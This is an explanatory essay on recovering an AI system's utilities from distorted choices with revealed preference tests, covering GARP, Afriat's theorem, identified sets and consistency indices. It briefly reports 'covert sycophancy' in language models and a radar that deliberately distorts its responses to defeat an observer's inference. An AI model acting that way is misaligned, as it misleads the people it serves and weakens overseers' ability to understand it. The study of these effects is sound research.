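# Recovering an AI system's utilities from distorted choices with revealed preference tests

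## Choices, utilities and distortions: the basic ideas

Revealed preference theory is a branch of economics for inferring what an agent values from what it chooses. Economists developed it to study consumers through their purchases, since they couldn't observe what consumers were thinking. Researchers now apply it to AI systems, mostly large language models that shop, plan or pick tasks on someone's behalf. The inference is fairly easy if the choices faithfully reflect the system's values, but it becomes hard when something such as the order of a list or a seller's badge systematically pushes the choices away from those values.

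### An agent with a budget

Suppose an AI agent runs a small machine-learning project. Each week it receives 12 credits to divide between hours of computing time and batches of labelled examples. An observer sees the prices and purchases and wants to know how the agent values the two goods.

In week 1 an hour costs 2 credits and a batch costs 1. The agent buys 1 hour and 10 batches. In week 2 the prices swap, and the agent buys 2 hours and 5 batches.

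Real experiments look much like this. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), an early language model divided budgets in decisions about risk, time, other people's payoffs and food. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, describes a general method in which the experimenter gives the model a role, prices and an income, asks for an allocation, then repeats the question with different prices and incomes. Andrews would keep the role fixed within each batch of questions, since there is no obvious reason for a model's choices as a grocery shopper to be consistent with its choices as a pension adviser.

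Other experimenters leave out prices and offer a choice between two tasks. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models pairs of tasks, such as alphabetising a shorter or a longer list of words. Each model had to name its pick and then start the task, so its choice had a consequence, unlike a stated preference. *Social Priors* (2026) used the same forced choice and ran every pair in both orders.

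### What a choice reveals

A *menu* is the set of options from which the agent chooses. A *bundle* is a combination of hours and batches, and the agent's menu in week 1 is a budget set, which contains every bundle that costs 12 credits or less. A *utility function* assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for better options. It *rationalises* a dataset if every observed choice has the highest number on its menu. The dataset here lists each week's prices and chosen bundle.

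Only the order of the numbers matters for such choices. If a utility function rationalises the data, so does its double, its cube, or any other transformation that keeps the order. Economists call a utility that carries only this ranking *ordinal*. Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 for three tasks predict the same choices, so an observer can't learn from those choices how much better the top task is.

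The table gives the cost of four bundles at each week's prices.

| Bundle (hours, batches) | Cost in week 1 | Cost in week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 10) | 12 | 21 |
| (2, 5) | 9 | 12 |
| (5, 2) | 12 | 9 |
| (10, 1) | 21 | 12 |

In week 1 the agent took (1, 10) although it could have had (2, 5) for 9 credits, so (1, 10) is *directly revealed preferred* to (2, 5). In week 2 the agent took (2, 5) although (10, 1) was within its budget. Chaining the two observations makes (1, 10) *indirectly revealed preferred* to (10, 1), even though neither week's budget allowed a choice between the two. "Revealed preferred" on its own means either directly or indirectly revealed preferred.

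Revealed preference tests assume that the agent always has some use for a little more. Without this assumption, a utility function that gives every bundle the same number would rationalise any data, as Krishnamurthy (2025) points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*.

Suppose the agent had instead bought (5, 2) in week 1 and, as before, (2, 5) in week 2. Each bundle cost 9 credits in the week when the agent spent 12 on the other, so each is directly revealed preferred to the other. This violates the *weak axiom of revealed preference* (WARP), which requires that if x is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle y, then y is not directly revealed preferred to x.

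WARP rules out some choices that a consistent agent could make, and it fails to detect some inconsistent ones. Suppose an agent faces week 1's prices twice and buys (5, 2) the first time and (1, 10) the second, spending exactly 12 credits each time. These choices violate WARP, but an agent that likes the two bundles equally could make them without being confused. Now suppose an agent picks task A over B, B over C, and C over A. No two of these choices contradict each other, so they satisfy WARP, but no ranking fits all three.

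The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) fixes both faults. It requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, then the agent never chose y when x was strictly cheaper. That is, x must cost at least as much as y at p(y), the prices at which the agent chose y. The tie between (5, 2) and (1, 10) satisfies GARP. The reversal between (5, 2) and (2, 5) violates it, because the agent paid 12 credits for (2, 5) when (5, 2) cost 9.

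GARP matters because of Afriat's theorem. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) states the theorem as an equivalence, in which choices satisfy GARP if and only if the consumer could have been maximising a continuous and increasing utility. Such a function is an *as-if utility*. It fits the choices but may not have produced them, and it is not unique. Krishnamurthy works on radars that adapt their signals to a target, and wants to recover what such a radar is optimising by watching how it responds to a manoeuvring drone. The method returns a set of utilities, and Krishnamurthy regards any single best estimate as useless because the choices fix only an ordering.

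Paul Samuelson introduced WARP in 1938 with the aim of "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" from economics, as quoted in Beck (2024), *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*. Hendrik Houthakker extended the axiom to chains of choices in 1950. Both men assumed that the observer knows the consumer's entire demand function, meaning what the consumer would buy at every possible price. Sydney Afriat moved to the realistic case of a finite list of purchases in 1967, according to the history in Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*. Varian (1982), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis*, then showed how to test such data and recover preferences from them without assuming any particular formula for the utility, and gave GARP its name. Beck remarks that a programme meant to rid economics of utility ended up supplying the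 tools for constructing utilities from choices.

### Where a distortion can enter

The *true utility* is the ranking or valuation that a system's choices are supposed to express. A *distortion* is a systematic influence that makes those choices differ from the ones that would best satisfy the true utility. Random errors are a milder problem because an observer can average them out by repeating the question. Repetition does not remove a distortion such as wording that biases the answer, because the bias is present each time the question is asked.

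A distortion can change how a model values the options. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed language models pairs of matched products, added a cue (one sentence of sales talk) to one of them, and raised its price until the model picked it only half the time. The surcharge at that point measures the cue's effect in money. At equal prices, models chose the product with the cue at least 95% of the time for each of six kinds of cue, so the cues looked equally strong, but the surcharges needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Buecheler and colleagues model the cue as adding a term to the product's utility, much as a hidden discount would.

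A distortion can instead act on the agent's perception of the menu or the prices. An agent that misreads a price, or gives little attention to later entries in a list, may still choose well from the menu it perceives. The product pairs in *A Cue's Hidden Price* also showed a bias towards the first option. If an agent always takes the first option and the experimenter balances the order, the agent will choose each product half the time, which can be mistaken for indifference. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), telling shopping agents to disregard position had mixed effects across models and did not remove the bias.

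An agent may also value the options correctly and see the menu correctly, but fail to act on its judgement. In an experiment from *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), a language model played a game with several options of unknown payoff. It had to compute a score for each option with a standard formula and then act on the scores. The model's written reasoning identified the right option 89% of the time, but the model often chose a different one, a pattern known as the knowing-doing gap. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) examined when language models call external tools, and traced most of the mismatches between needing a tool and using one to the step from judgement to action.

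An observer of choices sees none of this directly. Suppose a simulated shop manager orders too little stock after demand has risen. In the terms of *STOCKTAKE* (2026), the agent may never have recognised the shift, or may have written down the correct diagnosis and then placed the wrong order. An observer who sees only the orders must also consider that the agent may put a low value on keeping customers supplied.

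The lean towards the first option could likewise come from a small bonus added to that option's value, neglect of the rest of the list, or a habit of answering "A" whatever the reasoning concluded. This matters in practice because the three mechanisms lead to different choices under new conditions. For example, a large enough price difference will overcome a bonus but won't change the choice of an agent that never reads the second price.

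### The identified set

How much the observer can conclude depends on which distortions are possible, so the assumption about them needs a precise form. Write D for the dataset and u for a candidate true utility. Treat a distortion f as a rule that takes a true utility and returns the choices a system with that utility would make on each menu. A *distortion model* F is a collection of such rules: those the observer is prepared to allow. The *identified set* is then

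I(D, F) = { u : some f in F, applied to u, yields D }.

It contains every true utility that could have produced the data under at least one allowed distortion. Econometricians call this kind of problem identification. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes it as whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would look the same to an observer.

Allowing more distortions can enlarge the identified set but never shrink it. If a utility u belongs to I(D, F), then some distortion f in F produces the data D from u. Any larger set of distortions that contains F also contains f, so u remains in the identified set. An observer who allows more distortions out of caution may therefore reach less precise conclusions about the utility.

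This definition is based on the formal model in Rubinstein and Salant's *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (2012). In one of the paper's examples, someone ranks three political parties on two occasions, first as Left, Centre, Right and then as Centre, Right, Left. For a language model, the two occasions could be two wordings of the same prompt.

If F contains only faithful reporting, the identified set is empty, since no single ranking equals both reports. This result is useful because it refutes the assumption of faithful reporting. If F instead allows small errors, which can swap neighbours in the true ranking but never put the worst party above the best, the true best must stand above the true worst in both reports. Centre above Right is the only order the two reports share, so Centre is the true best and Right the true worst. The only ranking in the identified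 set is therefore Centre, Left, Right, which the person never gave. If F allows any error, the identified set contains all six possible rankings.

The middle case gives a single answer because it assumes that errors are small. Suppose the truth is Left, Centre, Right, and some strong influence scrambled the second report. The small-errors model would then exclude the truth and still give a single answer. A narrow identified set is useful only if F contains the distortion that actually occurred.

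### Two readings of "true utility"

All of this assumes that there is a true utility behind the choices, which economists in one respectable tradition deny. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) distinguish behaviourists, who hold that a preference merely re-describes a pattern of behaviour, from mentalists, who hold that it is a real state and that behaviour is evidence of it, just as instrument readings are evidence of electrons.

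On the behaviourist reading, preferring the first-listed product just is choosing it, so "distortion" has no meaning because there is no separate preference for the choice to depart from. If an observer finds that the system's choices fit no single ranking, there is still no hidden ranking to recover. The system has either no utility or a separate one for each *frame*, which is a way of presenting a menu that leaves the options unchanged.

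The main argument against this reading is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck uses an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. Anyone who infers from that choice that Sam likes wasabi will predict Sam's next meal badly. Beck adds that economists often cite preferences as causes of choices, which makes little sense if the preferences are the choices. Defenders of behaviourism answer that it keeps economics out of disputes about psychological mechanisms. Beck replies that *functionalism* offers the same benefit, because a functionalist can identify a mental state by its causes and effects without taking a position on what it is made of.

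That reply matters for AI systems because it lets someone ask about a language model's true utility without first settling whether the model is conscious. The model only needs some state that functions as a valuation across many choices. Whether any present system has such a state is an empirical question, and a good fit to choices does not settle it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven language models' choices between outcomes. Those utilities predicted 94% of further choices on average, yet the paper's subtitle refers to a "utility-behavior gap".

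Recovering a utility from distorted choices requires the second reading, in which a utility is a latent state that choices express imperfectly. Some who work with AI systems prefer something closer to the first. Wang and colleagues define preferences as dispositions to choose, partly to avoid questions about consciousness. But they found large position biases in several models and removed them statistically before reporting any preferences. They left in another effect, which they call "covert sycophancy", a strong avoidance of questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. On their scale, such a question would lose about 86% of comparisons with an otherwise equal one. Treating position as error and this avoidance as preference is sensible enough, but it cannot be inferred from the choices alone. It requires a *normative assumption*, an assumption about what counts as the system's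 utility and what counts as error. Sales cues raise the same difficulty. A best-seller claim may be good information about a product, so Buecheler and colleagues do not treat a cue's pull as proof of irrational bias.

### Six views

Researchers disagree about how large F has to be and where the knowledge to restrict it could come from. Their positions fall roughly into six views.

1. Consistent choices are enough: if the data satisfy GARP, the utility that rationalises them is the one to attribute to the system.
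2. Inconsistencies are limited errors, so an observer can measure their size with a *consistency index*, a number for how far the data are from satisfying GARP, and still read a utility off choices that nearly pass.
3. The distortion has a known form, and an observer can estimate its strength and subtract it.
4. The exact form is unknown, but weak restrictions on it are credible and recover part of the ranking.
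5. Data of other kinds, beyond the ordinary record of choices, can do the work that assumptions would otherwise have to do.
6. Behaviour alone never separates utility from distortion, a position whose central result is the impossibility proof of Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

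## The view that consistent choices reveal the utility

The simplest position assumes no distortion, so its distortion model contains only the rule that the system picks the best option on every menu. If some utility function rationalises the choices, the observer attributes that function to the system. The observer can do this with only a record of what the system chose and what it could have chosen, without a theory of its mistakes or a formula for its utility. Afriat's theorem supports this position, and its full form includes a method for constructing the utility function.

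### Afriat's theorem in full

Suppose an observer has T observations. In observation t the agent faced prices p_t and spent its whole budget on the bundle x_t. Write p_t·x for the cost of a bundle x at prices p_t. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, set out the theorem as an equivalence between three statements:

- A continuous, monotone and concave utility function rationalises the data.
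- The data satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers U_1, …, U_T and positive numbers λ_1, …, λ_T such that U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t p_t·(x_s − x_t) for every pair of observations s and t.

A utility function is monotone if more of any good makes a bundle better. It is concave if extra amounts never bring increasing returns.

In the inequalities, U_t can be read as the utility of the bundle in observation t, and λ_t as the utility that one more credit would have brought there. At the prices of observation t, moving from x_t to x_s costs an extra p_t·(x_s − x_t) credits. If returns to spending never increase, the move can't add more utility than λ_t times that extra cost.

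One direction of the equivalence is that any data rationalised by a utility satisfy GARP. If the agent could have afforded x_s when it bought x_t, then x_t has at least as high a utility as x_s. If x_s was strictly cheaper, the agent could have bought x_s and a little more, so x_t has a strictly higher utility. A violation of GARP is a chain of such comparisons that returns to its starting point with at least one strict step. This would give some bundle a higher utility than itself, which is impossible.

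Deriving the inequalities from GARP is the hard part. Krishnamurthy gives a short proof for data without ties, meaning that no chosen bundle costs exactly the budget of another observation. Under GARP, every other chosen bundle must have been too expensive in at least one observation. Otherwise, we could always move from one observation to another whose bundle was affordable in the first. With finitely many observations, these moves would eventually form a cycle, which GARP rules out.

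Suppose the observer sets aside that observation, n, and has already found numbers that work for the rest. The observer first makes U_n low enough to satisfy every inequality that limits it from above. The remaining inequalities compare the other bundles with x_n at the prices of observation n. Each of those bundles costs more at those prices than the agent spent, so a large enough λ_n satisfies all the remaining inequalities. The observer can build a complete set of numbers by starting from a single observation and adding the others one by one in this way. Data with ties need a longer proof.

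Finally, the numbers yield a utility function:

U(x) = the minimum over t of U_t + λ_t p_t·(x − x_t).

Each expression inside the minimum is a plane that rises with every good, so the minimum is continuous, monotone and concave. The inequalities imply that every plane is at or above U_s at x_s, and the plane for observation s equals U_s there, so the function gives x_s the value U_s. Any other bundle the agent could have afforded in observation s has p_s·(x − x_s) ≤ 0, so its value is at most U_s, the value of x_s. The function therefore rationalises the data.

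Krishnamurthy's version of the theorem makes a weaker assumption, that the agent always has some use for a little more, and still concludes with a concave utility. No finite list of purchases from ordinary budgets can therefore refute concavity without also refuting utility maximisation. This means an observer who constructs a concave function has learned nothing about whether the agent has diminishing returns.

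### The inequalities for two weeks of purchases

Take the agent with 12 credits a week, which bought (1, 10) at prices (2, 1) and then (2, 5) at prices (1, 2). The second bundle was 3 credits under budget in week 1, and the first was 9 over budget in week 2. The inequalities are therefore

U_2 ≤ U_1 − 3λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 + 9λ_2.

Together they require U_1 to exceed U_2 by at least 3λ_1 and at most 9λ_2. One solution is U_1 = 3, U_2 = 0 and λ_1 = λ_2 = 1. For h hours and b batches, the constructed utility is

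U(h, b) = min(2h + b − 9, h + 2b − 12).

This utility function gives the bundle (1, 10) the value 3 and (2, 5) the value 0. No bundle within the agent's week 1 budget, 2h + b ≤ 12, has a value above 3, and no bundle within its week 2 budget, h + 2b ≤ 12, has a value above 0.

If the agent had bought (5, 2) in week 1, its choices would have violated GARP, because each week's purchase would have cost 3 credits less than the other week's budget at that other week's prices. The inequalities would then be U_2 ≤ U_1 − 3λ_1 and U_1 ≤ U_2 − 3λ_2. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ_1 + λ_2), which is impossible when both λ's are positive.

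With more data, T observations give 2T unknowns and roughly T² inequalities. The inequalities are all linear, so standard linear programming software can look for a solution. The number of steps needed to check GARP directly grows with the cube of T.

### What the choices leave open

The solution above is one of many. Setting U_1 = 6 and leaving the other numbers alone also satisfies the inequalities, and gives

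V(h, b) = min(2h + b − 6, h + 2b − 12).

U and V rank some bundles differently, so V is not just U on a different scale. U gives (10, 1) the value 0 and (0, 8) the value −1, while V gives them 0 and 2. An observer with two weeks of data can't tell which of these bundles the agent would prefer.

The observer recovers a set of utilities and the comparisons on which they all agree. Varian expressed these comparisons as bounds on *indifference curves*, which join bundles that the agent values equally. The curve through (2, 5), for example, can't pass below week 2's budget line, because no bundle that cost 12 credits or less that week is better than (2, 5). Any bundle with at least 2 hours and 5 batches is at least as good as (2, 5). So is any bundle with at least 1 hour and 10 batches, because the agent revealed in week 1 that it prefers (1, 10). The curve has to run between the budget line and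 the region these bundles form.

If the observer also assumes concavity, the bounds become tighter. A mixture of two bundles must then be at least as good as the worse of the two, so (1.5, 7.5), halfway between the purchases, is at least as good as (2, 5). Without assuming concavity, Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) prove in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that the comparisons shared by every continuous, increasing utility that fits the data are exactly those in the revealed preference relation, extended by the principle that more is better. In that case, (1.5, 7.5) could be better or worse than (2, 5).

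The difference matters when the goods are payoffs in different states of the world. An agent that enjoys gambling may prefer either of two lopsided bundles to their average. Nishimura and colleagues point out that assuming concavity would rule out such an agent in advance and could produce false predictions about it.

Some applications need a single utility function anyway, and Krishnamurthy lists several conventions for picking one, such as taking the centre of the set of solutions to the inequalities.

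### When more data narrow the set

Mas-Colell (1977), in *The Recoverability of Consumers' Preferences from Market Demand Behavior*, showed that whether an agent's purchases reveal its preferences depends on which preferences the observer allows. He constructed two different preferences, both monotone and both with a taste for mixtures, that lead to identical purchases at every price, so no number of observations could distinguish them. He ruled out such cases with a Lipschitz condition, which roughly limits how abruptly the agent's trade-offs can change between nearby bundles. At most one preference that satisfies this condition fits the agent's purchases at all prices.

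That result still requires infinitely many observations. Kübler, Malhotra and Polemarchakis (2022), in *Exact inference from finite market data*, asked what finitely many can establish. They assume that preferences are smooth (represented by a utility function without kinks or flat stretches) and that purchases gradually cover the whole range of bundles. If the agent strictly prefers bundle x to bundle y, a finite number of purchases will reveal it. But the observer can't fix that number in advance, because any finite number of purchases leaves some pairs of bundles undecided.

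Many experiments with AI systems offer two options at a time instead of a budget. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) study this case in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*. An experimenter, Alice, offers Bob more and more pairs and at each stage picks a preference that fits all his choices so far. Given some technical requirements on the set of options, her estimates converge to Bob's preference if three conditions hold.

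1. The preferences Alice considers have no thick regions of indifference. Whenever x is at least as good as y, there must be options arbitrarily close to them for which the preference is strict.
2. The class of preferences she considers is closed, which means that a sequence of preferences in the class can't converge to one outside it.
3. Her questions eventually come close to every option and compare every pair of options that she uses.

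Chambers and colleagues give an example of what goes wrong without the second condition. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, Bob prefers larger numbers, and Alice never offers him 0. She could fit his choices with a utility that is 1 for the option 0, drops steeply to 0 just to the right of it, and then climbs back to 1. The fit is perfect as long as the drop lies to the left of every number she has offered, and with more data she can move the drop further left to keep it perfect. Her estimates then converge to a preference on which 0 is at least as good as every other option, although it is Bob's least preferred.

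Chambers and colleagues also let Bob make mistakes. Alice then picks the preference that contradicts the fewest of his choices. Her estimate converges to his true preference as long as he picks the better option more than half the time whenever he isn't indifferent. She doesn't need to know how often he errs or on which pairs. This condition tolerates a lot of random error, but a distortion can easily violate it. If a sales cue makes a system choose the worse of two products 95% of the time, Alice's method will rank the worse product higher.

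All of these results concern rankings. Economists often want to recover more, such as an agent's beliefs about uncertain events or its attitude to risk. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023), in *Recovering Utility*, show that recovering the ranking does not automatically recover these. For example, dividing a utility function by larger and larger numbers produces functions that all represent the same ranking, but they approach a function that is zero everywhere and so ranks no option above another.

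Chambers and colleagues prove that the uniqueness of a utility representation isn't enough to recover it from choices, though decision theorists usually assume it is. They solve this by using money payoffs, so that the agent should prefer one gamble to another if it pays more whatever happens. Under this condition, an experiment that recovers the agent's ranking of gambles also recovers its utility and beliefs in many standard models of choice under uncertainty.

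### Menus other than ordinary budgets

Few of the tasks that people give to AI systems come with a fixed price per unit. Cloud providers offer bulk discounts, and an agent may face a deadline as well as a spending limit. Forges and Minelli (2009), in *Afriat's theorem for general budget sets*, extended the theorem to such cases. Describe the limit in observation t by an increasing function g_t, which is negative for bundles inside the limit and zero for bundles exactly on it. The inequalities become

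U_s ≤ U_t + λ_t g_t(x_s),

and the constructed utility is the minimum over t of U_t + λ_t g_t(x). Ordinary budgets are the special case g_t(x) = p_t·(x − x_t).

Krishnamurthy notes that this also covers several limits at once. Suppose our agent has 12 credits at week 1's prices, and a supervisor can approve at most 8 items a week, whether hours or batches. Then g(h, b) is the larger of 2h + b − 12 and h + b − 8, and a bundle satisfies both limits exactly when g is zero or less. The constructed utility may no longer be concave, but the observer can find it with the same linear programming software. However, the observer has to know the limits.

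Nishimura and colleagues go further and allow any menu, including a short list of options without prices. The observer must supply a *dominance order*, which records when one option is objectively better than another. For bundles of goods, this is the principle that more is better. For lotteries over money, one lottery dominates another if, for every amount, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more. The test requires that if x is revealed preferred to y through a chain of choices and dominance comparisons, y does not strictly dominate x.

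Suppose an AI agent chooses between transcription services scored on accuracy and speed. It picks (5, 2) over (3, 5), and later picks (3, 4) over (6, 2). No service is offered twice, so the choices can't contradict each other directly. But suppose the agent's utility increases with accuracy and speed. The first choice then implies that (5, 2) has at least as much utility as (3, 5), which has more than (3, 4) because it is faster and equally accurate. The second implies that (3, 4) has at least as much utility as (6, 2), which has more than (5, 2) because it is more accurate and equally fast. Together, these would give (5, 2) more utility than itself, so no such utility fits both choices.

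Without a dominance order, every dataset passes the test, because total indifference would rationalise any choices. Nishimura and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who has an ideal position on each issue, so "more" is not better. An observer can still test the choices by assuming that the agent strictly prefers what it chose to everything it passed over, but this is a strong assumption, because the agent had to pick something even if it was indifferent.

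### An application to radars

The clearest application of Afriat's theorem to an automated system is the work on radars that adapt to a drone. In *Identifying Cognitive Radars*, Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues (2020) had to find something in the radar's operation that could serve as a budget, because a radar doesn't buy anything.

In one version, the radar divides its time among several drones. The share of time it gives each drone corresponds to the quantity bought. A drone's price is the precision with which the radar can already predict its movements, and the budget is a ceiling on average precision. The drones' operator can change the prices by manoeuvring, because a drone that moves erratically is harder to predict and so has a lower price. If each drone carries a detector that estimates its share of the radar's time, the operator has both prices and quantities and can apply the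 theorem.

The operator measures the radar's response with some error, which might cause an apparent violation of GARP. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore built a statistical test for utility maximisation, and a method for choosing manoeuvres that make the test less likely to give the wrong result. They assume that the radar responds as well as it can, so they don't cover the case where it detects the probing and responds badly to confuse the observer.

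Krishnamurthy later studied how a radar can make its utility harder to estimate. By giving up a little performance, the radar can adjust its responses until they barely satisfy Afriat's inequalities. The radar distorts its choices on purpose, and they still pass the test.

### A distorted valuation also passes

Passing the test is weak evidence when there are many goods, since Crawford and Tian prove that almost all possible purchases then satisfy GARP. But the main objection to the view applies even when the test is hard to pass, because a distortion that always replaces the true utility with the same other increasing utility will produce perfectly consistent choices.

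Suppose the true utility of h hours of computing time and b batches is h^0.5 × b^0.5. This is a *Cobb-Douglas* utility, so the agent does best by spending a share of its budget on each good equal to that good's exponent. It should therefore spend 6 of its 12 credits on each. Now suppose that something in its training or instructions makes it overvalue computing time, so that it acts as if the exponents were 0.8 and 0.2. It then spends 9.6 credits on hours and 2.4 on batches.

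| Prices (hour, batch) | Best bundle under the true utility | Bundle the system buys |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (6, 6) | (9.6, 2.4) |
| (2, 1) | (3, 6) | (4.8, 2.4) |

GARP holds for these two purchases and for any others the system might make, because each maximises h^0.8 × b^0.2. An observer who assumes a Cobb-Douglas formula will infer the wrong weights, 0.8 and 0.2, from a single purchase. An observer who assumes no formula will also infer a false preference from the purchase at prices (1, 1). The system bought (9.6, 2.4) when it could have afforded (6, 6), so the observer will conclude that it prefers (9.6, 2.4), but its true utility is higher at (6, 6).

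The distortion wastes a fifth of the system's budget. At prices (1, 1), the true utility is 4.8 for (9.6, 2.4) and 6 for (6, 6). An undistorted agent could reach 4.8 with 9.6 credits instead of 12. The same proportion is wasted at prices (2, 1), and checking the system's choices for consistency would not reveal the loss.

Collecting more data doesn't help. The system acts on a smooth preference, so by the theorem of Kübler and colleagues the observer will eventually learn every strict comparison in it. If the observer allows only faithful choice, the identified set is not empty and shrinks towards the ranking with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but it never contains the true utility. The convergence theorems guarantee only that the observer finds the preference that governs the choices, which may differ from the true utility.

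A distortion that varies between observations is easier to detect. Suppose the system puts a weight of 0.8 on whichever good is more expensive, perhaps because it takes a high price as a sign of quality. At prices (2, 1) it buys (4.8, 2.4), and at prices (1, 2) it buys (2.4, 4.8). It spends 12 credits each time, but the bundle it didn't buy would have cost only 9.6, so the purchases violate GARP. Consistency tests can expose some distortions, but a system whose distortion never changes will look perfectly rational.

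### A system that always picks its worst option

An extreme case shows how much the test depends on its assumptions. Suppose a system prefers task A to B and B to C, but always picks the worst task on the menu. It picks B over A, C over B, and C over A, exactly as a system with the reverse ranking would if it always picked the best. On finite menus like these, its choices satisfy every consistency axiom, including those that require chosen options to be strictly better than the rest, so the observer infers the reverse of the true ranking.

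The result can be different with budgets. Suppose the true utility is the total number of items, h + b, and the system must spend all 12 credits but always picks the bundle with the lowest utility. At prices (1, 2) it buys (0, 6), since any other way of spending 12 credits would buy more items. At prices (2, 1) it buys (6, 0) for the same reason. At the prices where the system spent 12 credits on one bundle, the other would have cost only 6, so each is revealed strictly preferred to the other, and GARP fails.

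This system fails the test because the test assumes that more is better. When the system pays 12 credits for (0, 6) although (6, 0) costs only 6, GARP treats the choice as a strict preference because the agent could have bought (6, 0) and spent the remaining 6 credits on something useful. But an agent that dislikes every item would gain nothing by spending them. If the observer drops the assumption and counts only bundles that cost exactly 12 credits as available, (6, 0) was not on the first menu and (0, 6) was not on the second. A utility of −(h + b) then rationalises both purchases.

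Even with the assumption, detection depends on which prices the observer tries. At prices (1, 2) and (1, 3), the same system buys (0, 6) and then (0, 4). The second bundle was affordable at the first prices, but the first bundle would have cost 18 credits at the second prices. GARP therefore holds, and the observer would conclude that the system values labelled examples.

The assumption that more is better is easy to defend when the options are sums of money, but harder when an AI system is choosing between tasks and nobody knows in advance which direction counts as an improvement. A dominance order has to come from outside the choice data. If the observer adopts one because they think it matches what the system must really want, they are making a normative assumption and going beyond the claim that consistent choices are enough to reveal the utility.

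### Prediction as a defence

Defenders can reply that an as-if utility is useful even if it isn't the true one, because it predicts what the system will do on similar menus. Krishnamurthy gives a prediction method that doesn't require choosing a particular utility. The observer takes a new budget and keeps as a possible choice every bundle that would satisfy GARP together with the existing data.

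In the two-week example, suppose both goods cost 1 credit in week 3 and the agent has 9 credits. Week 2's bundle of (2, 5) now costs 7, so whatever the agent buys will be revealed strictly preferred to it. The new bundle must have been unaffordable in week 2, or the agent would have contradicted itself. This rules out every purchase with 6 hours or more, so the observer can predict that the agent will buy fewer than 6 hours. More observations make the predictions more precise. For smooth preferences, Kübler and colleagues prove that enough data let the observer predict the agent's purchases to any desired accuracy throughout a range of prices, and that the observer can calculate the remaining margin of error.

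The wrong weights in the Cobb-Douglas example also predict well. At prices (1, 2), weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give (9.6, 1.2), which is what the system will buy. The true utility would wrongly predict (6, 3). Similarly, if a system always chooses its worst option, the reversed ranking of tasks correctly predicts its next pick.

I find no fault in this reply as far as it goes.

The recovered weights are enough for the drone operator, who only needs to predict where the radar will look next. But the predictions hold only while the distortion stays the same. If an engineer removes whatever made the system overvalue computing time, it will buy (6, 6) at prices (1, 1), while an observer relying on the old weights will still expect (9.6, 2.4). Someone who uses the recovered weights to program a replacement will build a system that wastes a fifth of its budget in the same way.

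## The view that inconsistencies are limited errors

Few real agents satisfy GARP exactly. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, examined two years of drink purchases by 267 American households, and only 16 passed. Many economists prefer to conclude that households like the other 251 have utilities but make limited mistakes in maximising them, rather than insist on perfect consistency and conclude that they have no utility at all.

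On this view, an observer who finds that an AI system violates GARP should measure how serious the violations are. If they are small, the observer keeps the ranking that best fits the choices and treats any choices that don't fit it as errors. The distortion model allows any rule that keeps the system's choices within some tolerance of the best available.

### Five ways to measure the gap

Suppose an AI agent buys 1 hour of computing time and 2 batches of examples when an hour costs 1 credit and a batch costs 2. The prices then swap, and it buys 2 hours and 1 batch. It spends 5 credits each time, when the other bundle would have cost only 4, so the purchases violate GARP. The example comes from *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (Lanier, Polisson and Quah, 2024).

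The most widely used consistency index is the *critical cost efficiency index* (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973. The observer picks a fraction e and counts a bundle as available only if it cost at most e times what the agent spent. Lowering e removes comparisons between bundles, and the CCEI is the largest fraction, up to 1, at which the violations disappear. In the example, e = 0.9 shrinks each budget to 4.5 credits, but the other bundle still costs less than that, so the violation remains. At e = 0.8, the budget is 4 credits, which equals the cost of the other bundle. GARP permits such ties, so the CCEI is 0.8.

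Afriat's construction of a utility also survives. Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, give the relaxed inequalities, which replace p_t·(x_s − x_t) with p_t·(x_s − e x_t). Here U_1 = U_2 = 0 and λ_1 = λ_2 = 1 solve them at e = 0.8, and the resulting utility is

U(h, b) = min(h + 2b, 2h + b) − 4.

Both purchases have value 0 under this utility. Each week the agent could have reached that value for 4 credits but spent 5.

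Varian's index uses a separate fraction for each observation and combines the shortfalls, for instance by adding them. In the example, shrinking one of the two budgets to just under 4 credits is enough, so the total shortfall can be arbitrarily close to 0.2. The *Houtman-Maks index* is the smallest number of observations that the observer must discard for the rest to satisfy GARP, which is one out of two in this example.

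Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead ask how much money a trader could extract from the agent. In week 1 the trader sells the agent (1, 2) for 5 credits and buys (2, 1) on the market for 4. In week 2 the trader sells the agent (2, 1) for 5 and buys (1, 2) for 4. The trader ends with the same stock it started with, and the agent has lost 2 of the 10 credits it spent. When there are many violations, the *money pump index* is the mean or median loss over all of them. Smeulders, Cherchye and colleagues (2013), in a comment on the paper, showed that the index is computationally hard to calculate for large datasets. Echenique and colleagues found many violations but mostly small losses in household food purchases, and could not reject the hypothesis that the consumers were rational.

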